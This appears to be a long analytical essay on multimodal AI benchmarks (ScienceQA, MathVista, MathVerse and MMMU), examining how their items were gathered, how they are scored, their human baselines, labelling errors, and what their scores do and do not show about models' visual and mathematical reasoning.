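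Models fine-tuned (trained further) on ScienceQA's training items soon passed the human baseline. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Multimodal-CoT, a system that works in two steps. One model reads the text and image and writes out its reasoning, and a second model receives the same input plus that reasoning and picks an answer. With 738 million parameters, the system scored 90.45%. LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters, scored 90.92%, which rose to 92.53% when GPT-4 settled the cases where its own answer and LLaVA's differed.

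Several results suggest that much of this is skill at IXL exercises. Multimodal-CoT still scored 83.97% without the image features. InstructBLIP got 60.50% on the items with images before training on ScienceQA, while a larger version that had trained on it got 90.70%. LLaVA scored almost the same on grades 7 to 12 (90.90%) as on grades 1 to 6 (90.93%), whereas the crowd workers scored nine points lower on the higher grades. Grade level no longer indicated difficulty for a model that had trained on every skill.

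Multimodal-CoT, which had beaten people on ScienceQA, scored 28.7% on MMMU's college-level questions, against 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Zhang and colleagues count this as good generalization because models ten times the size did no better, but none of those models had beaten people on a science test.

Lu and colleagues could have made a stricter split by using the skill labels to keep whole skills out of the training set. Scores on the held-out skills would have been much better evidence that a model can reason about unfamiliar science.

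### Lectures and explanations

The written explanations were the main novelty of ScienceQA. Its lectures give general background, and its explanations apply that background to the item. For a picture of a baby opening a cabinet door, the lecture defines force, push and pull, and the explanation is that the force is a pull because it is directed towards the baby's hand. Lectures accompany 83.9% of the items and explanations 90.5%, but there are only 261 different lectures.

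Lu and colleagues tested whether writing such text helps a model answer. Training UnifiedQA, a small text model, to write a lecture and explanation after its answer raised its score from 70.12% to 74.11%. For GPT-3, worked examples with explanations raised the score from 73.97% to 75.17%, a gain small enough to be noise. Both models gave the answer first, so the explanation could not have guided it.

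When GPT-3 wrote the lecture or explanation before the answer, its accuracy on 1,000 items fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%. Lu and colleagues attributed the drop to the limit on output length. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in a small text-only model, from 81.63% to 69.32%, although its outputs never reached the limit. In 56% of the 50 errors they read from the two-step version, the output included made-up details of an image the model had not been given, such as which poles of the magnets were closest. Supplying image features corrected 60.7% of those errors.

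GPT-3 scored 94.03% with the reference explanation in its prompt and 73.59% with only the lecture. The gap probably reflects the explanations more than the model's reasoning, because many of them nearly state the answer.

Benchmark accuracy doesn't count any of this text, since the software compares only the chosen option with the reference. GPT-3 got full marks for answering that mixing sand with gravel and crushing a mineral are both physical changes, even though it then explained that sand and gravel make concrete, a new substance. Human judges rated 65.2% of its explanations relevant, correct and complete, ten points below its accuracy.

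Scoring the explanations automatically would not have fixed this. UnifiedQA's explanations were the most similar to the references, but the judges accepted only 56.9% of them. Human judging takes three workers per explanation, which is presumably why leaderboards stayed with accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found that some references did not properly address the question, and had a language model rewrite those.

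### The image-only subset

Developers of image models now often report ScienceQA-IMG, the roughly 2,000 test items that have an image. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, followed the developers of InstructBLIP in using it to test how well a model handles science questions without training on them. This avoids the problem of the random split, at least for models whose training data actually excluded ScienceQA.

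A question can have an image that isn't needed to answer it. The LLaVA-1.5 scores in the table come from *SVIT* (2023), a paper on training data for image models.

| Test-taker | Received the image | Trained on ScienceQA | Items with an image (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (smaller version) | Yes | No | 60.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | Short captions | No | 67.43 | Lu and colleagues |
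| GPT-4 | No | No | 70.75 | *Visual Instruction Tuning* |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Yes | No | 71.2–71.6 | *SVIT* |
| LLaVA 13B | Yes | Yes | 88.00 | *Visual Instruction Tuning* |
| Multimodal-CoT, 738M | Yes | Yes | 88.25 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Crowd workers | Yes | No | 87.50 | Lu and colleagues |

On ScienceQA-IMG, LLaVA-1.5 with the images did about as well as GPT-4 without them. A developer could therefore raise an image model's score considerably by improving only its language component. Similarly, *VLIS* (2023) reports that the image model BLIP-2 fell far behind on ScienceQA and attributes this to its weaker command of language.

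### M3CoT: keeping the items that need several looks

Chen and colleagues estimated from a hand-checked fifth of ScienceQA that only about 8% of its items require several reasoning steps that use the image. They built M3CoT to consist entirely of such items. They removed items that could be answered from the text alone, then those with explanations of fewer than two steps, and experts confirmed that the rest needed the image at least twice. They then added mathematics and commonsense questions, using a language model to write many of the questions and options. M3CoT has 11,459 items, and its explanations average 10.9 steps, compared with 2.5 in ScienceQA.

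GPT-4V scored 91.64% on single-step ScienceQA items and 60.17% on M3CoT items with similar images. Two other image models, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, each dropped by about 29 points. Three screened college students averaged 91.17% on M3CoT, which suggests that people did not find it harder. Multimodal-CoT reached only 48.73% on M3CoT, even after retraining on that benchmark's training set.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of reasoning steps. Some of it probably comes from M3CoT's lower chance rate (28.56%), new subjects and machine-written distractors. The gap still shows that a model could score 90% on ScienceQA and have serious trouble with questions that require several looks at a picture.

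Newer models have closed part of the gap. On M3CoT's social topics, *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) reports direct-answer scores of 57.23% for GPT-4o, 81.40% for OpenAI's o1 and 81.76% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

### Where ScienceQA stands now

Scores on ScienceQA itself have been close to the maximum for years. In 2024, Chen and colleagues cited a system that scored 96.2% after training on explanations written by ChatGPT. A score that high suggests that few reference answers are wrong, unless the system learned the errors from the training set. It also leaves stronger models little room to improve.

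Researchers still use ScienceQA, sometimes under a label that overstates its level. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026) lists it with MMMU and MMMU-Pro under "Expert and scientific reasoning", although nine in ten ScienceQA items come from grades 1 to 8.

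## MathVista: one test assembled from 31 datasets

Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built MathVista to measure mathematical reasoning in visual contexts. It contains 6,141 questions that combine a picture with some mathematics. They took 88% of the questions from 28 existing datasets, including AI2D and ScienceQA (which Lu also led), and created three new datasets for the other 12%. The score is an average over bar charts, geometry diagrams, price tables, medical scans and photographs of people, so what it measures depends on which datasets they included and how many questions each one supplied.

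### Collecting the items

Nine of the 28 datasets were already about mathematics. Four consist of geometry problems, three of illustrated word problems and two of college-level questions. Lu and colleagues took at most 400 items from each, for a total of 2,666.

The other 19 are general VQA datasets, in which only some questions involve mathematics. Lu and colleagues found those questions in three steps:

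1. A program selected questions that had a numeric answer or contained a quantity word from a list, such as "fewest", "average", "triangle" or "rate". This gave 4,949 questions.
2. Three expert annotators judged whether each question involved mathematical reasoning, and the majority decided.
3. Lu and colleagues cut each dataset to 400 items at most, which left 2,739.

The annotators' written instructions classed a question as mathematical if the solver had to do something further with the numbers or symbols, or if it called for logical or abstract reasoning. Questions that required only counting, reading off a number or recalling a fact such as a date did not qualify. The three annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.775), but at least one question that breaks these rules got through. It shows a beaker and asks for the highest amount it measures, and the answer, 400, is a reading from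 the scale. The question probably got in because the word "highest" is on the program's list.

Lu and colleagues made the three new datasets to cover material they could not find elsewhere. IQTest has 228 puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, FunctionQA has 400 questions about graphs of functions, and PaperQA has 107 questions about figures in research papers from August 2023. These add up to 735, though they give the total as 736. Three reviewers answered each new question independently and disagreed on only six.

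### How the sources define mathematical reasoning

The cap of 400 stops one huge dataset from dominating the average, but it also makes a topic's weight depend on how many datasets covered it. Geometry had four, and 23.3% of MathVista's items involve geometry. Logical reasoning makes up 3.8%, which is almost exactly the share that comes from the IQTest dataset. Geometry therefore counts about six times as much as logic because of which datasets existed, not because of its importance in mathematics.

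Lu and colleagues label each item with one or more of seven types of reasoning: arithmetic (34.1% of items), statistics (30.5%), algebra (28.5%), numeric common sense (14.0%), science (10.7%), geometry and logic. Most labels are based on the source dataset rather than the individual question. When experts labelled 1,000 items by hand, they chose exactly the same types for 94.1% of them.

The geometry and algebra types overlap heavily because all four geometry datasets carry both labels. Roughly four-fifths of the algebra items are probably also geometry items, so GPT-4V's scores of 51.0% on geometry and 53.0% on algebra come largely from the same questions.

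Other researchers disagree about what the collection tests, and each of their descriptions fits some of the items. In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) object that 19 of the 28 sources cover peripheral tasks such as reading charts. Those 19 supply 44.6% of the items, so counting sources exaggerates the problem. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) group MathVista with benchmarks that depend strongly on reading text in images. Yuan and colleagues classify it as "STEM Reasoning".

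AI2D and ScienceQA each supply up to 400 of MathVista's textbook questions. A developer who reports good scores on all three benchmarks is therefore reporting some of the same evidence twice.

### Answer formats and scoring

Multiple-choice questions make up 55.2% of MathVista and have 3.4 options on average. The other 44.8% require an integer, a decimal number or a list of numbers. These answers are much harder to guess than a letter. Lu and colleagues' random guesser scores only 17.9% overall because it gets about a third of the multiple-choice questions right and leaves the rest of the test blank.

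The prompt tells the model being tested which answer format to use, for example a number with two decimal places. Because the response may run to several paragraphs, GPT-4 then extracts the final answer, using five worked examples of extraction as a guide. A program converts the extracted answer to the required format and compares it with the reference.

Lu and colleagues tested the extractor on 200 responses and report an accuracy above 99.5%, which means it made no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. That would not matter when comparing GPT-4V with random guessing, but it could matter when comparing two models whose scores differ by one point.

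### The 2023 results

Lu and colleagues tested 12 models on a public subset of 1,000 items called testmini. GPT-4 received only the question text, two worked examples and a chain-of-thought prompt. The item counts in the table and the guessing rate for geometry are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Subset | Items | Random guessing (%) | GPT-4, text only (%) | GPT-4V (%) | Crowd workers (%) |
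|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures and charts | 269 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 |
| Geometry problems | 208 | 21.6 | 44.7 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| Word problems | 186 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 57.5 | 73.0 |
| Textbook questions | 158 | 19.6 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| General visual questions | 179 | 26.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 49.9 | 60.3 |

Lu and colleagues took the low overall blind score of 29.2% as a sign that models have to reason about the images. That is true of the word problems. In one, the model must find the mode of the number of laps a racing driver completed on each of five days, and the numbers appear only in a table in the image. GPT-4 got 16 of the 186 word problems right without images, and GPT-4V got 107 right with them.

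On the geometry problems, by contrast, GPT-4 got 93 of 208 right without seeing a diagram, only 12 fewer than GPT-4V. A typical item states that triangle ABC has a right angle at C, that AC is 8 and that AB is 10. It asks for the sine of angle B, which can be worked out without the diagram. GPT-4V could have gotten most of its geometry score by applying trigonometry to the text.

Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the images, produced by Google's chatbot Bard, together with any text that separate software could read in them. GPT-4's overall score rose from 29.2% to 33.2%, but the effect varied by type of question. On word problems the score rose from 8.6% to 31.2%, because the software could read the tables. On geometry it fell from 44.7% to 31.7%. Bard's descriptions sometimes included things that were not in the picture, and GPT-4 did worse with a wrong description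 of a diagram than with none.

Lu and colleagues tested a guessing strategy that always gave the most common testmini answer for each type of question, such as option B when there were two options and 2 when the answer was an integer. It scored 26.3% overall, more than any of the seven open image models, which scored between 19.8% and 26.1%. On word problems it scored 20.4%, more than twice what GPT-4 got from the text. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the strategy relies on knowing the answers in advance. But the answers are uneven enough for a model that picks up the pattern to gain several points.

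Some of the published comparisons use too few questions to be meaningful. The logical reasoning scores are consistent with a subset of only 37 questions. Lu and colleagues note that the open model LLaMA-Adapter V2 outperformed GPT-4V on logic by 2.7 points, and suggest that open models can be superior in certain niches. On 37 questions, that gap is nine correct answers against eight.

A correct answer also did not guarantee correct reasoning. Crowd workers examined 250 of Bard's responses and judged that 14.9% had the right answer with a partly or completely wrong explanation. Bard's overall accuracy was 34.8%, so if it did about as well on those 250 items, roughly two in five of its correct answers came with faulty explanations.

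### What "above human" means here

The 60.3% human score comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, five of whom answered each testmini question. Lu and colleagues required a high-school diploma and a good record on the site, and kept only workers who correctly answered two elementary word problems. Each worker had 20 minutes for those two problems and five test questions, or a little under three minutes per question.

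That is enough time to add up prices but not to solve an unfamiliar physics problem, and 10.8% of MathVista's items are at college level. Also, 6.6% of the items are in languages other than English, including Chinese and Persian, and the screening did not test workers' language skills. Workers scored 52.6% on college items and 58.2% on high-school items.

They also scored only 70.4% on elementary-school items. People who can pass an arithmetic check should not miss three in ten of these. Carelessness, unclear questions and wrong reference answers could all contribute, and the published scores don't show how much each one does. If much of the gap comes from the questions or their reference answers, no one can realistically score 100%.

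In 2023, GPT-4V beat the workers on high-school items, 61.8% to 58.2%, and led by about two points on geometry and on textbook questions. The geometry and textbook leads are well within the noise for groups of 208 and 158 items. GPT-4V trailed the workers most on elementary items, and Lu and colleagues suggest that models had seen too little material made for young children. Another likely reason is that elementary items, like the word problems, depend more on their pictures.

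Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 63.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 67.7%, so ordinary commercial models have been "above human" on MathVista for some time. The human score is the average of screened adults working quickly on a mixture of school and college questions, so beating it does not mean that a model outscores a mathematics student, let alone a mathematician.

### The public thousand and the hidden test set

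The remaining 5,141 items form the official test set. Lu and colleagues kept its answers private to prevent contamination and set up a website to score submissions. They drew testmini so that every source dataset appears in it in nearly the same proportion as in the whole benchmark.

Researchers usually report scores on testmini. Yang and colleagues use it to compare more than 15 models, and the human baseline exists only for testmini. It is quicker to run and anyone can score it, but its answers have been public since 2023. Lu and colleagues withheld the answers only for the larger test set, which few people use.

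Testmini and the hidden set seem similarly difficult. GPT-4 with image descriptions scored 33.2% on testmini and 30.5% on the hidden set, and the image model LLaVA scored 26.1% and 25.4%. Lu and colleagues call these differences minor, and they are small enough to be due to chance. For a model that scores 65%, the sampling error on testmini's 1,000 items is about 3 points either way, so testmini is poorly suited to ranking models with close scores.

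Researchers have also begun to train on testmini directly. *Label-free steering* (2026), which improves a model by adjusting a tiny fraction of its parameters, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the testmini questions without their answers. The model answered each question many times and was rewarded for whichever answer came up most often. Its score rose from 61.6% to 65.4%. The procedure doesn't reveal any reference answers, but the new score isn't comparable with that of a model seeing the questions for the first time.

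### Wrong labels and unanswerable items

Lu and colleagues had reviewers independently answer the 736 new questions. They report no comparable check on the reference answers of the 5,405 items from older datasets, so MathVista inherits any errors in them. They acknowledge that one item can't be solved without measuring an angle in the drawing. It gives the magnitude of an acceleration and asks for one component, and the reference answer depends on the angle being 25°.

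The audit for *Label-free steering* found a larger group of bad items, 49 testmini questions that ask for the age gap between two people in a photograph. A model has to recognise both people, recall when they were born and subtract. Only the subtraction is mathematics, and the annotators' instructions ruled out questions that rely solely on recalling dates.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got all 49 age-gap questions wrong, mostly by replying that the gap could not be determined. That is the sensible answer for photographs of strangers. Bard failed one of the questions by replying that it could not help with images of people. In Messick's terms this is construct-irrelevant variance, since a developer's policy on identifying people can lower a model's score on a mathematics test by up to 4.9 points. After its extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 0 to all 49 questions. It was right once, on a pair whose reference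 answer was 0, but its explanation wrongly claimed that the two people were the same person.

Some of MathVista's image-type labels are wrong too. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports items tagged as pie charts or line plots whose image is a bar chart. These errors don't affect the overall score, but they make breakdowns by image type less reliable, including Lu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4V beat people on scatter plots.

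Yuan and colleagues removed items that models could answer without the image, that nearly all models got right, or that had defects. Average scores across four benchmarks, including MathVista, then fell by 22.5 points. Part of that drop is automatic because deleting easy questions lowers any average, and the combined figure does not show how much MathVista alone contributed.

### Later scores

In Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Canvas-of-Thought*, two strong models from 2025 answered three of the five subsets with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

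| Subset | GPT-4V, 2023 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Crowd workers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problems | 50.5 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 48.4 |
| Figures and charts | 43.1 | 72.1 | 84.4 | 59.7 |
| General visual questions | 38.0 | 54.8 | 69.3 | 55.9 |

GPT-5 was almost 35 points ahead of the crowd workers on geometry and a point behind them on general visual questions. The age-gap items may explain some of this difference. They presumably belong to the general visual questions, where they would make up 27% of the items, so a model that declined all of them could not score above 73%. The two models are only 3 points apart on geometry but 14.5 points apart on general visual questions, and part of that gap could arise because one model guesses who is in a photograph more often than the other.

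Test conditions also affect the score. Yang and colleagues report 68.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on testmini, 6.6 points above the starting score in *Label-free steering* for the same model on the same questions. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts and answer extraction probably differed.

### MathVerse: the same problem in six versions

MathVista's geometry scores did not show whether models were reading the diagrams at all. Zhang and colleagues, including Pan Lu and Kai-Wei Chang, who had also worked on MathVista, designed MathVerse to find out. They first took 120 problems from existing benchmarks and deleted any text that repeated what the diagram showed. Most models' accuracy dropped sharply, often below what they had scored with the full text and no diagram.

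MathVerse has 2,612 high-school problems: 1,746 in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 on functions. Just over half come from older geometry datasets. The rest come from homework and practice websites, including IXL, the source of ScienceQA.

Annotators sorted the text of each problem into three kinds of information. Take this made-up problem: "In triangle ABC, D lies on AB and E lies on AC. DE is parallel to BC. AD = 4, DB = 2 and DE = 6. How long is BC?" (The answer is 9.)

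- The first sentence is descriptive information, because anyone can see it in the drawing.
- That DE is parallel to BC is an implicit property, which takes a more careful look.
- The three lengths are essential conditions. Nobody can work them out from an unmarked drawing.

The annotators then produced six versions of every problem, for a total of 15,672 questions. The scores below are final-answer accuracy on a sample of 788 problems. The human scores come from ten college students.

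| Version | In the text, besides the question | In the image | GPT-4V (%) | Qwen-VL-Max (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Description, properties, conditions | Diagram | 54.7 | 30.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | Properties, conditions | Diagram | 41.4 | 26.1 | 70.9 |
| Text-only | Description, properties, conditions | No image | 48.7 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Vision-intensive | Conditions | Diagram | 34.9 | 24.1 | 61.4 |
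| Vision-dominant | Properties | Diagram with conditions marked | 34.4 | 24.1 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | Nothing, and the question is in the image too | Diagram, conditions, properties, question | 31.6 | 21.4 | 66.7 |

GPT-4V lost 23 points between the text-dominant and vision-only versions, and the students lost 4.5. More than half of GPT-4V's loss came from the first deletion, which removed only sentences that the diagram made redundant. The students barely noticed it. Taking away the diagram instead cost GPT-4V just 6 points and the students almost 30. So GPT-4V got much of its information about the figure from the words, while people got it from the drawing. (Zhang and colleagues' prose gives GPT-4V's text-only score as 41.1%. The 48.7% in their table is more likely to be right, because they also write that GPT-4V beat the students on this version.)

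GPT-4V could still use the diagram when the description was removed, but much less well than it used the same information in a sentence. The text-only model GPT-4 scored 46.5% with the full text and 20.7% without the description. GPT-4V scored 41.4% on the shorter text with the diagram, so the diagram probably added around 20 points to its score.

The vision-intensive version may be partly unfair. Lines that look parallel in a drawing need not be parallel, so a careful solver would want the problem to say whether they are. The students did worse on this version than on any other with a diagram, which suggests that some problems were missing information needed to solve them. The vision-dominant version is a cleaner test because it keeps every condition and changes only where the conditions appear.

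Zhang and colleagues also report that some models did better without any diagram, by 5.1 points for Qwen-VL-Max and 5.6 for InternLM-XComposer2. These gains appear only under a scoring method that gives credit for intermediate steps. GPT-4 lists the key steps in a response, GPT-4V marks each step $s_i$ and the final answer $s_A$ as 0 or 1, and the score is

$$0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + 0.3 \, s_A.$$

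A response with three of four steps right and a wrong final answer scores 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525. Without the diagram, final-answer accuracy fell from 30.7% to 28.9% for Qwen-VL-Max and from 22.3% to 16.5% for InternLM-XComposer2. One explanation for their higher step-based scores without the diagram is that they made fewer statements about it that a grader could mark wrong. GPT-4V also grades its own work under this method, and Zhang and colleagues had to give it extra notes on function graphs because it misread the graphs. The accuracy figures are the safer evidence, and they do not show that the diagrams did harm.

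Stronger models still score lower when the words are moved into the image. *VisTIRA* (2026) turned 5,000 text-only maths problems into clean pictures of the same text. GPT-5 solved 73.9% of them as pictures, 6 points fewer than as text. Blurring, tilting and tinting the pictures to resemble phone photographs widened the gap to 7.3 points. The problems had no diagrams, so the loss came only from reading the text. MMMU-Pro includes a similar vision-only input.

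Models can also rank differently on MathVerse than on MathVista. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o on MathVista by 67.7% to 63.8% but trails it on MathVerse by 41.2% to 50.2%. GPT-4o's MathVerse score was well short of the students' overall score, which Zhang and colleagues put at 64.9%. The students' average across the five versions with a diagram was 67.7%.

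## MMMU: college exam questions with images

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) uses college exam questions instead of school exercises. Its 11,550 questions cover 30 subjects, from pharmacy to music, and each includes at least one image. *JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most widely used benchmark for tracking the strongest image models. People gathered MMMU's questions by hand from teaching material, whereas MathVista reuses older datasets.

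### Collecting the questions

To choose subjects for *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) started from a list of common university majors and kept those that regularly use images. They dropped law and linguistics because they could not find enough suitable questions. The remaining subjects fall into six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering.

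About 50 college students, some of them co-authors of the paper, then collected questions in their own fields. They used textbooks, quizzes, exams and free online material, and wrote new questions when needed. Their instructions required college-level questions in English, each with an image and either one correct option or a short answer. The instructions did not ask them to check that the image was needed, which helps explain why Yuan and colleagues measured a blind score of 51.2%.

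The students found about 13,000 questions. The researchers looked for duplicates by comparing wording and web addresses, fixed formatting and typing errors, and deleted the easiest tenth. Many of the remaining questions have an image in the middle of the text. About 7% have several images, and in 3% the answer options are images. One of these gives four graphs as options for the curve $r^2 = \sin(2\theta)$.

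To reduce contamination, Yue and colleagues told the students to prefer questions whose answers were printed elsewhere, such as at the back of the textbook or in a separate document. If a web page with the question is in a model's training data, the answer is then less likely to appear right after it. This protects only partially, because a model trained on the whole textbook was trained on the answers too. The rule may also have made mistakes more likely, since someone had to match each question to its answer, and only 17.6% of the items have a written explanation that a checker could use to spot a mismatch.

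### The "Expert AGI" claim

Yue and colleagues present MMMU as a benchmark for "Expert AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Yue and colleagues take their definition of Expert AGI from a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which requires reaching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. College exams seemed a natural starting point because universities use them to assess people with specialised training.

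Yue and colleagues argue that a strong MMMU score should be necessary for Expert AGI, which ought to have broad and deep subject knowledge. They caution that a strong score is not sufficient, because nothing links a particular score to the 90th percentile of skilled adults and an AGI would have to do much more than take college exams.

MMMU excludes law, so a system could do very well on it and still be useless at drafting a contract. In Messick's terms, the construct is underrepresented. The exam format also leaves out most of what experts do in the subjects MMMU covers, such as examining a patient or running a project.

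The second half is more doubtful. Yue and colleagues don't define a strong score, and a system could lose points for reasons that have little to do with expertise, such as wrong reference answers. Some of the material is also below expert level. Their example of an open question asks for the area of a logo drawn on a grid of one-inch squares. The logo divides into five squares with sides of √2 inches, so its area is 10 square inches, which a good middle-school pupil could work out. One of the listed subfields of geography is the International Geography Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

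### How the subjects are weighted

The overall score is a micro-average, which means that every item counts equally and a discipline's weight depends on how many items it has. If discipline $d$ has $n_d$ items and a model answers a share $p_d$ of them correctly, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_d n_d\, p_d}{\sum_d n_d}.$$

The test set has 10,500 questions, with 2,784 in technology and engineering and only 947 in the humanities and social sciences. Among single subjects, chemistry has 603 questions and literature 112. These proportions probably reflect how many questions the students could find, and Yue and colleagues don't present them as a judgement about which fields matter most.

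The table shows results for GPT-4V, the strongest model that Yue and colleagues tested themselves in 2023. The last column gives the median score of three students per subject on the smaller validation set.

| Discipline | Subjects | Test items | Share of test (%) | GPT-4V, test (%) | GPT-4V, validation (%) | Middle student, validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and engineering | 7 | 2,784 | 26.5 | 41.7 | 36.7 | 79.1 |
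| Science | 5 | 2,426 | 23.1 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 84.7 |
| Health and medicine | 5 | 1,752 | 16.7 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 78.8 |
| Business | 5 | 1,428 | 13.6 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 86.0 |
| Art and design | 4 | 1,163 | 11.1 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
| Humanities and social science | 4 | 947 | 9.0 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| All | 30 | 10,500 | 100 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 82.6 |

GPT-4V did worst in engineering, which has the most items, and best in the humanities, which have the fewest. Without any change in its accuracy within each discipline, its test score would rise from 55.7% to 59.9% if all six disciplines counted equally, and to 61.7% if engineering and the humanities swapped item counts.

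Reweighting affects rankings less, because most models have similar strengths and weaknesses. With equal weights, the stronger open models also gain about four points. Models with close scores can still change places. LLaVA-1.5 trails BLIP-2 on the published score, with 33.6% against 34.0%, and leads with equal weights, with 37.0% against 36.8%. Both gaps are within the noise.

### Subjects that barely need the image

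Yue and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on the text alone, and it scored 33.8%, about ten points above chance. The results varied widely by subject. In art theory, GPT-4 scored 28.7% from the text and GPT-4V scored 75.5% with the images. In literature, the scores were 82.1% and 89.3%, so most of the questions could be answered from the text alone.

Yue and colleagues then gave weaker text-only models either a caption of each image or the words that a text-reading program found in it. Neither helped much overall. FLAN-T5-XXL, for example, rose from 31.2% to 31.9% with either one. They concluded that MMMU requires a deeper joint reading of text and images. This is weak evidence, because a model that scores so close to chance may simply lack the subject knowledge to use a good description. In literature, where FLAN-T5-XXL already scored 56.2%, the extracted words raised its score to 75.0%. Many of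 those images presumably contain text.

### Difficulty tiers

The students recorded a difficulty level for each question they collected, and the researchers later sorted the questions into very easy, easy, medium and hard. They dropped the very easy ones, roughly 10%, as too simple for the benchmark. Of the remaining questions, 28% are easy, 45% medium and 27% hard. The scores below are for the test set, where random guessing gets 23.9% overall.

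| Model | Easy, 2,946 items (%) | Medium, 4,917 items (%) | Hard, 2,637 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 76.1 | 55.6 | 31.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 41.3 | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL | 41.0 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 39.4 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Fuyu-8B | 28.9 | 27.0 | 26.4 |

GPT-4V's score fell by 45 points from easy to hard questions. Fuyu-8B's score hardly changed, and the other three models' scores fell by between 12 and 15 points. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the advantage of more advanced models almost disappears on hard questions.

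Much of that pattern comes from guessing, because a weak model's score can't fall far when it starts near the chance rate. If the chance rate is 23.9% in every tier, the know-or-guess formula implies that GPT-4V could answer about 69% of the easy items, 42% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones without guessing. LLaVA-1.5 could answer about 23%, 12% and 4%. GPT-4V's lead shrank in percentage points as the questions got harder, but its estimated share stayed roughly three times LLaVA-1.5's.

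The labels were meant to describe difficulty for people, but they also predict difficulty for GPT-4V. Whether they predict human scores is unknown, because Yue and colleagues don't break down the students' results by tier. The results by discipline suggest that people and models struggle with different subjects. On the same 900 validation items, the middle student's score varied by 7 points between disciplines, while GPT-4V's varied by 36. The students' weakest discipline was health and medicine, one of GPT-4V's better ones.

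Difficulty ratings can also reflect faults in the questions. An unclear question, or one with a wrong answer in the key, would look hard to the person rating it. If the hard tier had more of these questions, a low score there would partly measure question quality, but nobody seems to have compared how often faulty questions appear in each tier.

### Answer format and the random-pick rule

MMMU has 10,861 multiple-choice questions (94% of the total) and 689 open questions that require a number or a short phrase. Responses are often several paragraphs long, so a program searches them for the final answer using fixed patterns. If it finds no valid answer, it marks an open question wrong, but for a multiple-choice question it picks a random option as the answer.

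The random pick raises a model's score by $u \times g$ on average, where $u$ is the share of items on which the model gives no valid answer and $g$ is the chance rate. A model that gives no valid answer on 10% of a set of four-option items gains 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 points. The rule also adds noise, since 90 random picks among the 900 validation items could shift the score by about 0.9 points either way from one run to the next.

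There is a reasonable case for picking a random option when a model declines to answer. A model that always guesses gets about a quarter of its unknown items right, and the random pick gives a model that declines the same chance. Students taking multiple-choice exams are often told to guess for the same reason. But the rule hides failures that users would care about, such as refusals and garbled responses. It also raises the scores of text-only models, since one that replies "I cannot see the image" presumably receives a random option.

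*JMMMU-Pro* (2025), which builds on a Japanese version of MMMU, drops the rule and marks unreadable answers as wrong. Scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable for models that often fail to give a valid answer.

The mix of formats also makes chance rates differ between subjects. Random guessing earns 31.7% on music but only 10.5% on electronics, presumably because electronics has far more open questions. GPT-4V scored 38.6% on music and 27.0% on electronics. After the correction for guessing, its scores are about 10% on music and 18% on electronics. These corrected scores are rough, but even with a chance rate of 25% for music, they would be about equal.

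### Students as the human baseline

Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each subject, to answer the 30 validation questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The published scores are 76.2% for the "worst" experts, 82.6% for the "medium" and 88.6% for the "best". These scores are a much harder baseline to match than those of the crowd workers on ScienceQA and MathVista, who worked quickly and often on subjects they had not studied.

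No individual scored 88.6%, because each student answered only 30 questions. That figure presumably combines the top scorer from each subject, and 76.2% combines the bottom scorers. The best of three scores on a short test is partly luck. A student whose long-run accuracy is 82.6% has a standard error of 6.9 points on 30 questions, so the best and worst of three equally able students would typically finish about 12 points apart, close to the published gap of 12.4. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck, because the three students answered the same questions. The middle score of 82.6% is still a better basis for comparison than either extreme.

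"Expert" is a generous label for these students, who had not yet finished their degrees. Three people per subject are also too few to locate the 90th percentile of skilled adults. But the students answered questions only from their own field, while a model has to answer questions from all 30 subjects. Almost any individual would score far below 82.6% on the whole test.

### What GPT-4V got wrong

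To find out why GPT-4V failed, expert annotators examined 150 of its wrong answers, chosen at random, and identified the root cause of each.

| Cause | Share of the 150 errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Misreading the image | 35 |
| Lack of knowledge | 29 |
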